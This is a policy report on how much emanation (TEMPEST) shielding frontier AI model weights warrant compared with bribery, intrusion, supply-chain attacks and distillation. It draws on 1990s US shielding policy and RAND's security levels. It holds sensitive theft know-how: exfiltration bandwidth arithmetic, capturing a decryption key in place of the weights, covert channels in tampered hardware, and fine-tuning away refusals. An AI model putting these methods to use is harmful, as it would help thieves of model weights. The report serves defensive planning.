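# How much emanation protection frontier model weights warrant relative to other theft routes

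## Model weights, emanations and the other ways to steal a model

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers until the model does its task well, and anyone with a copy of them can then run the model. Emanations are the radio, electrical, acoustic and optical signals that working equipment gives off unintentionally. These signals can reveal what the equipment is processing, and governments have protected secret machines against this since the Second World War. Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, now have to decide whether their data centres need the same protection. A spy who wants the weights could try to pick up signals through a wall, but could also bribe an engineer, break into the network or tamper with a supplier's software. A developer has to guard against all of these with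 one budget.

### What a thief gains

A thief who steals one copy of a model's weights avoids nearly all the expense of the model, because that expense comes before the weights exist. Researchers at RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief also needs the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into. RAND's researchers thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights, and noted that an attacker might infer it from them.

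Someone who steals a model's weights can use it without the developer's safeguards. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, one of the RAND researchers, observed that a developer's monitoring of its users is irrelevant once the model runs on someone else's computers, and that a little further training removes whatever refusals the developer trained in. A better model usually follows within months, but Nevo said that whether the stolen one keeps its value depends on what the thief wants it for. A country that steals a model to catch up economically gets a temporary lead, though it might be worth years. Someone who wants to do something terrible, and has stolen a model capable of it, has no reason to care that a newer one exists.

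The size of a model's weight file is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the bytes that each one occupies. Developers commonly store a parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, and often round it to eight or four bits to make the model cheaper to run. We can check this calculation against Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download. The developer's description, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion parameters at four bits each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026) put the actual download at 1.56 terabytes. The small excess is expected because four-bit formats also store scaling factors and developers tend to leave some layers at higher precision. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, but a thief needs the whole set because different tokens use different parts of it.

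The sizes of the leading closed models are much less certain. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated them by quizzing models on obscure facts, reasoning that a model must store in its parameters any fact it can't derive. Li converted the quiz scores to sizes using a line fitted to 93 open models. This gave about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a 90% band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and about 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5, with a band from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. There is reason to take these wide bands seriously. Li's first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion, but the figure fell to about 1.5 trillion when Benjamin and Lawrence removed ambiguous questions and an undocumented scoring rule. They regarded the swing more as a sign of trouble in the method than as a better estimate.

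Developers' own figures are firmer where they exist. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports that Musk told investors Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 4. (That makes Grok 4 about 3 trillion. Li's method gives 2 trillion, which is a third too low but inside its band.) *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the size of a smaller model. A working range for 2026 is therefore 1 to 6 trillion parameters, which takes up between half a terabyte for the smallest model at four bits and 12 terabytes for the largest at 16 bits. Most of the arithmetic below uses one terabyte, a round number near the bottom of that range, so it makes theft look easier than it would be for a larger model.

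### Listening to an honest machine, and hearing from a compromised one

TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study of revealing emanations and for the measures against them. *Background on TEMPEST* (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), a Congressional Research Service memorandum, traces the subject to Bell Labs during the Second World War. An engineer there noticed that an oscilloscope some distance away reacted whenever an encrypting teletypewriter was running, and found that the oscilloscope's display revealed the plain text of the message.

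Any physical effect of a computation can leak information about it. Currents switching on and off in a chip or cable emit radio waves, which a well-aimed antenna may pick up from as far as a mile away if there is little interference. A machine's power draw varies with the work it is doing. Keys make slightly different sounds, so a microphone near a keyboard can capture a password, and an indicator light may flicker in time with the data. In the near field of a radio signal, with a probe almost touching the chip, an attacker can often isolate one component. In the far field, the signal travels as an ordinary radio wave and is weaker and mixed with signals from everything else in the building.

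Such an effect is called a side channel when an attacker uses it to infer a secret. Nevo's example is RSA, a widely used form of encryption that raises a number to a secret power. The usual method works through the secret exponent one binary digit at a time, squaring a running total at every digit and also multiplying where the digit is 1. Squaring and multiplying draw different amounts of electricity, so one recording of the power supply during the computation, known as a trace, can reveal the exponent digit by digit.

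In all these cases the attacker only listens to an uncompromised machine doing its normal work. The attacker cannot choose what leaks and, as Jaikaran and Benson point out, probably has to know the type of device in advance to make sense of the signal. But listening leaves nothing on the machine for a defender to find.

In a covert channel, by contrast, the attacker has already put malicious code or altered hardware into the machine to send data out by a hidden path. The code might, for example, load and idle the processor in a pattern that a receiver outside the building decodes as ones and zeros. Because the attacker chooses the signal, they can make it strong and regular, repeat whatever the receiver missed, and send the most valuable data first. But an insider, an intruder or a supplier must first compromise the machine, which is the hard part, and the emanation only carries the data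 out. This is worth the trouble mainly where there is an air gap, meaning that no network connects the system to the outside world, because otherwise the network is a far better way out.

People often confuse covert channels, which rely on hostile code inside the machine, with eavesdropping on the emanations of an uncompromised machine, and this weakens the argument about protecting weights. A fast covert channel in a laboratory is not evidence that anyone can read weights off an uncompromised machine from the street. Nor should the difficulty of such eavesdropping reassure a defender whose machines already contain hostile code.

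### The other routes

Insiders have the shortest path to the weights. Nevo imagined 50 employees who can read the weights, each with a 98% chance of not stealing them. The chance that none of them steals the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so a theft is more likely than not.

Network intrusion means breaking in from outside and copying the files through the developer's connections. Intruders often rely on zero-days, software flaws that nobody has yet publicly reported. Nevo described machine learning software as shockingly insecure even by ordinary standards, because the whole industry is rushing to market.

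A supply-chain attack reaches its target through something the target buys or downloads. One example is the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to Russian intelligence. The attackers corrupted a software company's updates, which opened backdoors into 18,000 organisations. They used these backdoors to plant malware in more than 200 of the organisations, and nobody noticed for about 14 months.

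Physical access covers stealing a drive, tampering with a server and planting a device. Nevo mentioned a USB cable, on sale for $180, with a hidden component that lets an outsider control the connected computer by radio. An attacker only needs to leave one on an office's cable shelf.

Finally, a competitor can query the model through its public service and train another model on the answers, a process called distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that American security agencies accuse China-based companies of doing this, and *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) puts the number of companies at six. Distillation produces an imitation without taking the original weights, but that may be good enough for a competitor that wants most of the capability cheaply.

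### How long it takes to move a model

The main objection to emanations as a theft route is a matter of division:

time = bits to move / bits per second

Moving a terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits) takes about 253 years at 1 kilobit per second and about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office network.

| Secret | Bits | At 1 kilobit per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
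| 256-bit key | 256 | 0.26 seconds | under a microsecond |
| 1 terabyte of weights | 8 × 10^12 | 253 years | 2.2 hours |
| Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) | 1.2 × 10^13 | 395 years | 3.5 hours |
| 12 terabytes of weights | 9.6 × 10^13 | about 3,000 years | 27 hours |

A thief who wants to steal one terabyte within a year must send about 250 kilobits per second continuously, and one who wants it within a month must send about 3 megabits per second. Rounding the weights to fewer bits before sending them can reduce the data severalfold, but a channel of 1 kilobit per second would still be far too slow. The measured speed of covert channels therefore matters a great deal. A passive listener would probably do even worse, because the leaked signal is faint and the attacker may need many traces of the same computation to recover a single number.

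The size of the weights also hinders theft over a network, though less. RAND's researchers noted that large files make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent, and a developer can watch for terabytes of data leaving its network. An insider who copies the weights to a portable drive avoids both problems.

The objection fails for the first row of the table. A key is the secret number that unlocks encrypted data, and a 256-bit key passes through even a very slow channel in about a quarter of a second. If the thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a backup, the key is all they still need. The size of the weights therefore protects them against slow channels only if the thief can't get access to them by stealing something small, such as a key.

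### Distance, shielding and noise

Defenders have three kinds of countermeasure against emanations. They can keep attackers at a distance. The US government has used safe zones of many hundreds of feet, and in the far field every doubling of the distance cuts the received power to a quarter. They can also shield the equipment or the whole room with metal, and filter the cables that pass through the wall to keep the signal from leaving along the wiring. Engineers measure the loss of signal, or attenuation, in decibels. Every 10 decibels divides the power by ten, so a room with 100 decibels of attenuation lets through one ten-billionth of it. Finally, defenders can mask the signal with noise, for instance by running many devices at once. Shielding works against both listeners and covert channels, but noise does less against a compromised machine, which can repeat its message until it gets through.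 Encryption is a different kind of defence. A listener on a cable or a disk picks up only scrambled data, but in normal operation a processor has to unscramble the weights before it can calculate with them. This is true even of confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps data encrypted except inside a protected processor and can prove what code is running there.

### Two positions

On one view, emanations are a poor way to steal a model and protection against them can wait. Jaikaran and Benson give the best general argument for this view, which is that ordinary cyberattacks work so well that an attacker seldom needs to collect anything indirectly. They add that large data centres already have some accidental protection, because many machines run at once, far from the public and behind hardened walls. In December 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers,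 Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that put both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is enough to stop criminals but not states. A company with security that weak would gain little from shielding against emanations. The view is right if attackers still have easier ways in, if emanations are too slow to carry the weights and reveal no key that an attacker could use instead, and if a developer can add the shielding later at a tolerable cost.

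The opposing view concerns the strictest facilities, those meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Such attackers look for whichever route is still open, and a building that stops insiders and intruders but ignores emanations leaves them one. Jaikaran and Benson also acknowledge that a foreign intelligence service may prefer passive collection in some situations because it avoids the risk of discovery that comes with putting malicious software on a device. For this view to hold, the facility must have closed the easier routes, or be about to, and emanations must give the attacker a key, a useful part of the weights or a way to move data across an air gap. If shielding is much cheaper to build in than to add to a finished hall, developers would have to decide on it years before their other defenses reach that standard.

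## The United States cuts its own emanation spending, 1991 to 1994

In the early 1990s the US government concluded that it had overspent on protecting its secrets from emanation attacks at home. For decades it had required agencies and contractors to use shielding or distance to protect equipment that processed classified information. The Joint Security Commission, in *Redefining Security* (1994), called strict TEMPEST measures inside the country "a prime example of a security excess". The Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence had asked the commission for a simpler and more cost-effective security system, so it was looking for savings. Its argument is still close to the one people now make against shielding AI data centres.

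### What the protection cost

A 1991 report by the CIA's inspector general set off the cuts. It called on the intelligence agencies to check their domestic TEMPEST requirements against the actual threat. In the chapter *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security*, the Commission wrote that the outcome suggested that "hundreds of millions of dollars" had been spent on a vulnerability with "a very low probability of exploitation". The chapter doesn't give a more exact sum, the period of the spending or a list of sites.

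*DOD TEMPEST Protection* (1986), by Congress's auditors at GAO, gave a similar figure, but it was hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the Defense Department alone. GAO took the estimate from a departmental commission and warned that nobody knew the true total, because TEMPEST had no budget line of its own. At that rate, a decade of protection would have cost billions, so the 1994 figure probably covers only part of the cost.

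According to the Commission, a TEMPEST computer normally cost twice as much as an ordinary one, although GAO cited an Air Force estimate of only about a quarter more. A manager at a large aerospace company reported that shielding two secret American programs in the same building from each other had doubled the cost of a renovation, from $1.5 million to $3 million. Another contractor planned two shielded enclosures but, after a site evaluation, used cheaper measures that still worked and saved an estimated $800,000.

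Much of the waste came from skipping that evaluation. GAO found that officers at four Air Force locations demanded TEMPEST equipment for all classified processing without asking whether the site needed it. Elsewhere the military was too lax. An Air Force audit of 214 contractor systems found that most were handling classified information without the required TEMPEST inspection.

Doubts about the domestic threat predated the inspector general's report. *TEMPEST Low Emission Controlled Design* (Gabrielson, 2002), a course for engineers, dates them to 1983, when General Stilwell, a senior Defense Department official, asked for a review of the policy because the threat inside the United States appeared minimal. New rules in 1984 distinguished domestic sites from foreign ones, but in 1986 GAO found that the armed services were still applying them slowly and inconsistently.

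### The case against shielding at home

By 1994 many agencies were already waiving TEMPEST measures inside the United States. The Commission explained that they thought a foreign government was unlikely to risk collecting emanations there. An attacker has to get close to the target, collect signals for a considerable time, and have the expertise to interpret them. Inside the United States, a foreign intelligence service would have to do this in surroundings it did not control, where somebody might find the receiver and arrest its operators.

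The record of detected attacks seemed to support this. The Commission wrote of "the absence of a domestic threat", though a few paragraphs earlier it had called the threat "minimal". It also cited a classified study of 40 years of searches for hidden microphones and similar devices. Routine searches of domestic facilities had found few, and the overwhelming majority of technical attacks on American interests took place overseas.

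Spies also had better options than intercepting emanations. The Commission observed, in its discussion of safes, fences and alarms, that the great majority of past losses involved insiders, whose clearances let them get around the physical barriers. It knew of no documented case of a foreign agent breaking into a classified area inside the United States. The Commission did not repeat the point about insiders in its pages on TEMPEST, but it applies even more strongly there, because a service that recruits an employee gets whole documents and doesn't have to reconstruct them from a faint signal.

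In Recommendation 47, the Commission advised agencies to use TEMPEST measures within the United States only where they had "specific threat data" and the head of the department or agency approved. It still wanted an active TEMPEST program overseas. Domestically, it thought it prudent to continue spot checks and to consider emanations when reviewing any site that stored specially protected information. Some agencies disagreed and kept their domestic measures. They believed that the measures discouraged attacks and that technical advances would make the equipment more vulnerable in future.

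### Would anyone have noticed an attack?

The weak step in this argument is inferring that there are no attacks because none have been detected. Passive listening leaves no trace on the machine. If inspectors had a 5% chance of detecting each listening operation, the chance that ten operations would all escape notice would be 0.95^10, or about 60%, so finding nothing would barely help to distinguish ten operations from none. If inspectors had a 50% chance each time, all ten would escape only about once in a thousand, and finding nothing would be strong evidence that few attacks had taken place.

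The real chance of detection is above zero because a listener has to put a receiver somewhere. *TEMPEST*, a declassified National Security Agency article, describes an American officer's inspection of the 200-foot zone around a small cipher centre in Japan in 1962. The officer found an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital carport about 100 feet away, with wires running through the wall. It had disappeared by the next day. All the television antennas on the hospital roof pointed towards Tokyo except one, which pointed at the cipher centre. In 1964 searchers found more than 40 microphones in the US embassy in Moscow, and a large metal grid buried in the cement ceiling above the communications area.

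Americans abroad could find such things, so their finding so few at home is some evidence that there were few to find. But a search for bugs covers the facility, and would probably miss a receiver in a rented flat or a parked van.

The agencies that kept their shielding had also objected that, if shielding discourages attackers, the lack of attacks may have been a result of the spending and not a sign that it was unnecessary. In its 1986 audit, GAO found contractors processing classified information with no TEMPEST precautions, so spies had unprotected targets to choose from. That partly answers the objection, but there is little reason to think that anyone at those sites would have noticed an attack.

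The claim that interception takes a long time also needs qualifying, because the time an attacker needs depends on the machine and on the size of the secret. During the Second World War, according to *TEMPEST*, the Army doubted that anyone could exploit Bell Labs' discovery in the field. Bell's engineers set up on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from an Army cipher centre, and recorded its signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text. The article adds that few people have matched that speed since, and Jaikaran and Benson note that the mechanical switches in such machines gave an eavesdropper a lot to capture. An estimate for one target therefore can't simply be carried over to another.

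The contrast between home and abroad supports the Commission better than the clean domestic record does. Washington knew that foreign governments used the technique, but judged that they would not take the risk on American soil. A memorandum of September 1995 from NSTISSC, which wrote the government's *TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities* (1993), mentions a list of hostile countries "known to exploit compromising emanations". Boak (1981), in *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, had warned colleagues at the National Security Agency against saving money by relaxing technical standards on the assumption that the Soviets were not very proficient. That warning was about security standards in general, and it applies most to cuts that assume incompetent attackers. The cut in domestic TEMPEST spending relied more on attackers being cautious, which is a safer assumption as long as they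 have easier ways to get the same secret.

### A specialist at each site

The new rules came out on 29 November 1993, three months before the Commission's report. Under them a certified specialist reviews a site's exposure, but the review alone does not oblige anyone to install protection. If the specialist decides that the site needs protection, NSTISSC requires them to recommend the most cost-effective measure that keeps the revealing signals within the "inspectable space". This is the space around the equipment where interception is impractical, or where someone has the legal authority to find and remove a listening device. Guards and a controlled car park can therefore reduce the need for metal shielding.

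The specialist has to weigh at least six factors:

- the site's location, including how close it is to the premises of threatening countries
- the volume of secret information that it handles
- the sensitivity of that information
- how long the information will stay valuable
- who controls access to the building and the area around it
- what emanations the equipment gives off

The U.S. Air Force's *Emission Security Countermeasures Reviews* (2001) shows how this worked on a base. Anyone who wanted to process classified information first had to contact the local security office, which decided whether the threat justified a review. If it did, the office worked out the inspectable space, identified the emanation characteristics of the equipment, chose countermeasures and estimated their cost. A certified specialist at headquarters then validated the choice. The aim was to provide appropriate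 protection "at the least possible cost".

These rules are looser than Recommendation 47, because a specialist can recommend shielding based on a general assessment of risk, without specific evidence of a planned attack. Under the section *Technical security* in the Code of Federal Regulations, agency heads must likewise decide on the basis of risk. STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026) reproduces the Defense Department's inspection checklist of 17 June 2026, which applies TEMPEST considerations to all locations outside the continental United States but only to selected ones inside it. Where these considerations apply, the inspector must verify that a certified specialist has assessed the site.

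Gabrielson reports that the cost of TEMPEST inside the United States fell significantly after the policy changed, though lower sales raised the price of each piece of protected equipment. The Commission worried that the 1993 rules set no standard for measuring a facility, and in January 2026 Jaikaran and Benson found no information about a uniform policy across the federal government.

### From government offices to AI data centres

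Much of this reasoning applies to an AI developer with a data centre inside the United States. A foreign service that wanted to listen would again have to work in surroundings it did not control, and the developer can make this harder by buying the land around the building. If the fence stands 2,000 feet out instead of 200, a far-field receiver at the fence gets one hundredth of the power, a loss of 20 decibels without any shielding. The cables would still need filters, because extra land does not stop signals that leave along wires. In 1951, according to *TEMPEST*, the CIA reported reading plain text a quarter of a mile down a cipher machine's signal line. A private company also has no power to search a van on a public road, so its inspectable space may end at its own fence unless the police help.

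The argument is much weaker for a data centre abroad, where the host government controls the surroundings. Under the Defense Department's standard, such a site would always need an assessment.

The value of a developer's secrets is also concentrated in far fewer places. In the mid-1980s, according to GAO, the Defense Department had authorised more than 12,000 contractor facilities to handle classified material. Shielding even a fraction of them was expensive, and a listener outside any one of them could pick up only what its machines were processing at the time. A developer may keep its best model in a handful of buildings, each holding a complete copy, so it has fewer places to shield and more to lose at each. A low probability of attack was a good reason to stop shielding thousands of offices, but it is a weaker reason to leave one building unshielded when a single theft there would do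 great damage. Another U.S. Air Force instruction told units to make protection proportional to the threat and to consider the potential damage to national security. However, the six factors in a review include how long a secret stays valuable, and a model that will be surpassed within months may rate lower on that factor than a long-term war plan.

The equipment is different too. Gabrielson describes a government program that endorsed cipher equipment and excluded vendors under disqualifying foreign ownership or influence. In another program, for TEMPEST products, a manufacturer needed written approval for any engineering change and had to retest the product afterwards. AI data centres run on commercial processors, power supplies and cables, many of them made abroad and bought without such checks. A hostile government that tampered with a component before delivery could use it as a covert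 channel. The attacker would then control part of the surroundings, which the agencies had assumed a foreign government could not do inside the United States. That situation would be closer to the Moscow embassy, where someone had built a metal grid into the ceiling, than to an office in Virginia.

Finally, a developer is less able to wait for specific threat data than the agencies that cut their shielding. Those agencies could consult a classified annual assessment of the TEMPEST threat, and NSTISSC required the certified specialist to be a government employee. A developer would need the government to share both the intelligence and the expertise, and would need time to act on a warning. Gabrielson lists as a common misconception about TEMPEST the belief that engineers can always add protection after finishing the electronic design. A developer that decides against shielding for now should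 therefore still get a specialist's assessment before construction starts, while it can still change the plans cheaply.

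## RAND's security levels and where they place emanation attacks

AI developers have no equivalent of the classified threat assessment that an American agency could consult when deciding whether to shield a building. The nearest public substitute is a RAND survey of expert opinion, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). It lists 38 ways to steal a model, estimates how well five classes of attacker could carry out each one, and uses the estimates to help sort defences into five security levels. The levels have since become a common yardstick, and recent news reports used them to place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. A developer that follows the levels will take no measures specifically against emanations until SL4.

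### How the authors scored each attack

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the wider security industry, four were independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND used these interviews and published cases to compile a list of attack vectors, which are specific methods within the broader theft routes. A vector qualified if RAND found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that had never become public. The list includes a few methods that only intelligence services use, which qualified under the last criterion.

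The authors then defined five classes of attacker by the resources behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one, with limited expertise | several days | up to $1,000 | hobbyist |
| OC2 | one capable professional | several weeks | up to $10,000 | opportunistic hacker |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals, or an insider | several months | up to $1 million | criminal syndicate, disgruntled employee |
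| OC4 | 100 | a year | up to $10 million | state agency on a standard operation |
| OC5 | 1,000 | years | up to $1 billion | leading state on a top-priority operation |

Insiders belong to OC3 because they already have access, although they have far less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate. The most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most.

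For each vector and class, the experts estimated the chance that one operation would succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The experts commented on tentative scores and discussed them in workshops, though most commented on only a minority of the vectors. The published scores roughly reflect where opinion centred and are rounded, not strict averages. RAND overruled any expert who called an attack infeasible for a class when records showed that an attacker of that class had carried it out.

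### Side channels compared with bribes, suppliers and software flaws

Emanations fall under the vector that RAND calls side-channel attacks. It scores 1 for every attacker short of a state, 2 for a standard state operation and 3 for a top-priority one. Many of the alternatives score much higher:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side channels, including emanations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
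| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Compromising services and equipment that the developer uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

For OC5 attackers, 29 of the 38 vectors score higher than side channels and six score the same. Only a military takeover and a backdoor deliberately built into the access control system score lower. The contrast is greatest for OC3 attackers. The experts gave a criminal syndicate or an insider a 60% to 80% chance of succeeding through a bribe, a supplier or a zero-day, and at most a 20% chance through a side channel.

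Besides emanations, the vector also includes attacks through a processor's cache, in which one program infers what another is doing on a shared machine, and attacks that deliberately cause faults in a chip. An attacker who can use any of these methods has at least as good a chance as one limited to radio, sound, light and power. The scores for emanations alone should therefore be no higher than those in the table, and could be lower.

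In an appendix, Nevo and colleagues report that many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights directly through a side channel, because the weights are large and the channel is slow. They add that a side channel could still capture a key that decrypts the weights, or a credential that gives access to them. Most of their examples involve small secrets like these, and none involves the theft of model weights. In one, the CIA used microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy to pick up the emanations of a cipher machine. In another, researchers extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment. Nevo and colleagues expected attacks on AI hardware to improve, because graphics processors and similar chips are relatively new and therefore more vulnerable, and because side-channel attacks on AI models were still at an early stage.

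RAND lists covert channels separately, under digital access to air-gapped networks. That vector scores 4 for OC5 attackers, but radio probably accounts for little of the score since, according to RAND, attackers typically carry data out of isolated networks on USB drives.

### What each level requires

RAND's rule is to introduce defences against a given vector at the lowest security level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on that vector. Side channels first score above 1 at OC4, so the first defences against them belong at SL4. RAND didn't apply the rule mechanically, because it also considered how measures interact and where a system needs backup defences, but the published levels for side channels match the rule.

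The summaries of SL1, SL2 and SL3 do not address emanations directly, though a few of their measures help incidentally. SL2 requires guards at the data centre, and SL3 requires regular searches for intruders and unauthorised devices, which might find a receiver inside the building.

At SL4 the developer must protect the machines that hold the weights against eavesdropping and "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks", mostly through where it places them. Devices that store or use the weights must not share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window, or stand near a thin wall with an untrusted space on the other side. A developer that rents cloud computing needs at least a separate room for its own hardware. Staff must keep phones and laptops away from the machines and remove any cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi modules that the machines don't need, which leaves fewer parts that a covert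 channel could use. SL4 doesn't require full TEMPEST protection. None of these measures involves metal shielding, and most should cost little if the developer plans for them before laying out the building.

SL4 also requires confidential computing where it is available. RAND specifies that the protected part of the processor should resist physical attacks, but notes that the versions for graphics processors did not yet do so in 2024. An attacker close enough to put a probe on the chip would therefore still have had signals to measure.

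SL5 adds three measures that bear on side channels:

- Dedicated hardware on any external connection to the protected environment must inject noise and time delays.
- The time that a computation takes must not depend on the values of the weights, so that nobody can infer the weights by timing the model's answers.
- Any system with access to the weights needs protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence.

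For the last of these, RAND refers developers to the government's specifications for a SCIF, a secure facility for handling classified intelligence. This requirement is the most likely to lead to a shielded room, but it might not. RAND gives a SCIF-like room as its example of full TEMPEST protection, yet under the government's 1993 rules a specialist might decide that a data centre in the middle of a large, guarded American site needs no metal shielding. The developer could then argue that it had met SL5 without any. RAND also doesn't require government accreditation, which leaves open who would carry out the review.

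Another SL4 measure gives a rough standard for judging covert channels. Hardware must limit the continuous connections out of the protected environment so that together they can carry only a small share of the weights in a year. The authors suggest 5% but call for more research on the right figure. For one terabyte of weights, 5% is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second. A hidden radio channel bypasses this limit, and one that ran at 13 kilobits per second all year would double the amount that could get out. By the same standard, a channel of a few bits per second would hardly matter unless it carried a key.

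### Closing every route, but in what order?

Two of the principles in *Securing AI Model Weights* are in tension. The first is that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap in protection against another, because either attack could be enough to steal the weights. A developer with excellent software security can still lose its model because an employee takes a bribe or somebody leaves a less protected copy on another server. On this principle, a facility that ignores emanations has a gap no matter how well it vets its staff.

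Nevo and colleagues' second principle is that an organisation should generally bring the controls of one level to maturity before it invests in the next, because cost and effort rise significantly from level to level. A developer that has not yet reached SL3 should therefore deal with software updates, insider threats and access to the weights before emanations.

An example with invented figures shows how both principles can be right. Suppose an attacker tries three independent routes, each of which would yield the whole model. Bribery and an attack through a supplier each have a 60% chance of success, and emanations have a 40% chance, which is set high. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 90%. Perfect shielding would cut that to 84%, a drop of about six percentage points. If the developer had already reduced the first two routes to 5% each, the chance of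 theft would be about 46%, and perfect shielding would cut it to about 10%, a drop of 36 points.

*Securing AI Model Weights* allows an exception to its recommended order. An organisation that needs to climb several levels within a few years may have to identify the slowest higher-level measures and start on them while it is still working on the lower levels. The report's examples are isolated networks, physical limits on bandwidth and special hardware for holding weights, which it says might take five years.

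In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply the same attacker classes to the techniques behind a model instead of its weights. They place radio shielding at level 4, together with noise against side channels and monitoring for radio leaks, and they advise organisations that expect to need this level to begin investing in shielding early. They ask for more at level 4 than the earlier study did, perhaps because a technique is a smaller secret than a model's weights. It can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so even a slow channel could be enough to steal it. A developer that wants level 4 protection for its research may therefore need some shielding anyway, though perhaps only around the rooms where researchers work and not around every server hall.

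In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that the United States should start developing the tools for SL5 early, without necessarily deploying them all at once, so that the option exists if AI systems become vital to national security. For emanations, this would mean helping commercial hardware makers adopt emission-control technology, including by licensing or releasing the government's own where relevant, and setting up testbeds where specialists try side-channel attacks on AI hardware. Nevo also proposes studying which existing buildings could be retrofitted, then building small prototypes. Full-scale SL5 facilities would come last and cost tens of billions of dollars. This order makes sense for shielding in particular, because testing real hardware costs far less than shielding a hall that turns out not to need it.

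### Where the experts disagreed

Nevo and colleagues report that their experts held especially varied views on two vectors, side channels and access to large numbers of zero-days. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that developers should put significant effort into reducing it. They also agreed more about what criminals can do than about what states can do, and emanations are a problem in RAND's scores only when the attacker is a state.

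This disagreement weakens the placement at SL4, which a one-point change in a score could have altered. If the OC4 score had been 1 instead of 2, the rule would have put the first emanation measures at SL5. If the OC3 score had been 2, it would have put them at SL3, alongside the first insider-threat programme. Opinions were so scattered that their rounded centre could plausibly have been one point higher or lower.

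The experts also disagreed about the two highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Shielding is worth paying for only if both views are wrong, meaning that the strongest states can get past SL3 but a better-defended facility could stop most of their attempts.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts' opinions depended partly on their professional background. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical measures, including facilities with emanation shielding, were necessary or worth the cost. Experts from the intelligence community mostly considered such measures essential for defending against states.

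The intelligence experts may know more. Many of the national security experts whom Nevo and colleagues consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. But people may overrate precautions they have worked under for years, and a background in classified work doesn't always lead to support for shielding. The Joint Security Commission drew on a classified study of technical attacks and still concluded in 1994 that strict domestic TEMPEST measures were excessive. The split is also weak evidence because the study's workshop, held in May 2025, had only one specialist in radio attacks among its 20 participants.

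### Scores for an ordinary company

The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 defences. By the time a developer considers SL4, and with it whether to shield a data centre, it will have restricted access to the weights, started an insider-threat programme and checked its suppliers. Those measures make bribes, compromised suppliers and zero-days less likely to work. They do little about emanations, which no level below SL4 addresses. The gap between side channels and the other vectors should therefore narrow as a developer climbs the levels, and it could disappear. The table is good evidence that an ordinary company should address other threats first, but much weaker evidence about a facility that has already addressed them.

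The definition of success is also broad, since an attack counts if it directly contributes to the attacker's ability to steal the weights, even if the attacker needs other methods to finish the theft. The OC5 score of 3 therefore doesn't mean that a top-priority operation has a 40% to 60% chance of stealing the model through emanations alone. For side channels, success probably means capturing a key or a password. The same definition applies to every vector, but a bribed engineer with access to the weights might carry out the whole theft, whereas someone who has captured a key still needs the encrypted file.

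The method can also understate the threat. Each score describes one operation, but a developer may face several. If a state agency has a 20% chance per attempt and makes five independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 67%. The rule for assigning defences requires none against an attack that scores 1, even though that score can represent a chance of nearly 20%. Nevo and colleagues also point out that states reuse the capabilities they build, so the cost of developing an attack overstates the cost of one more operation. An intelligence service that already owns the receivers and employs people who can interpret the signals would pay relatively little to add a data centre to its targets.

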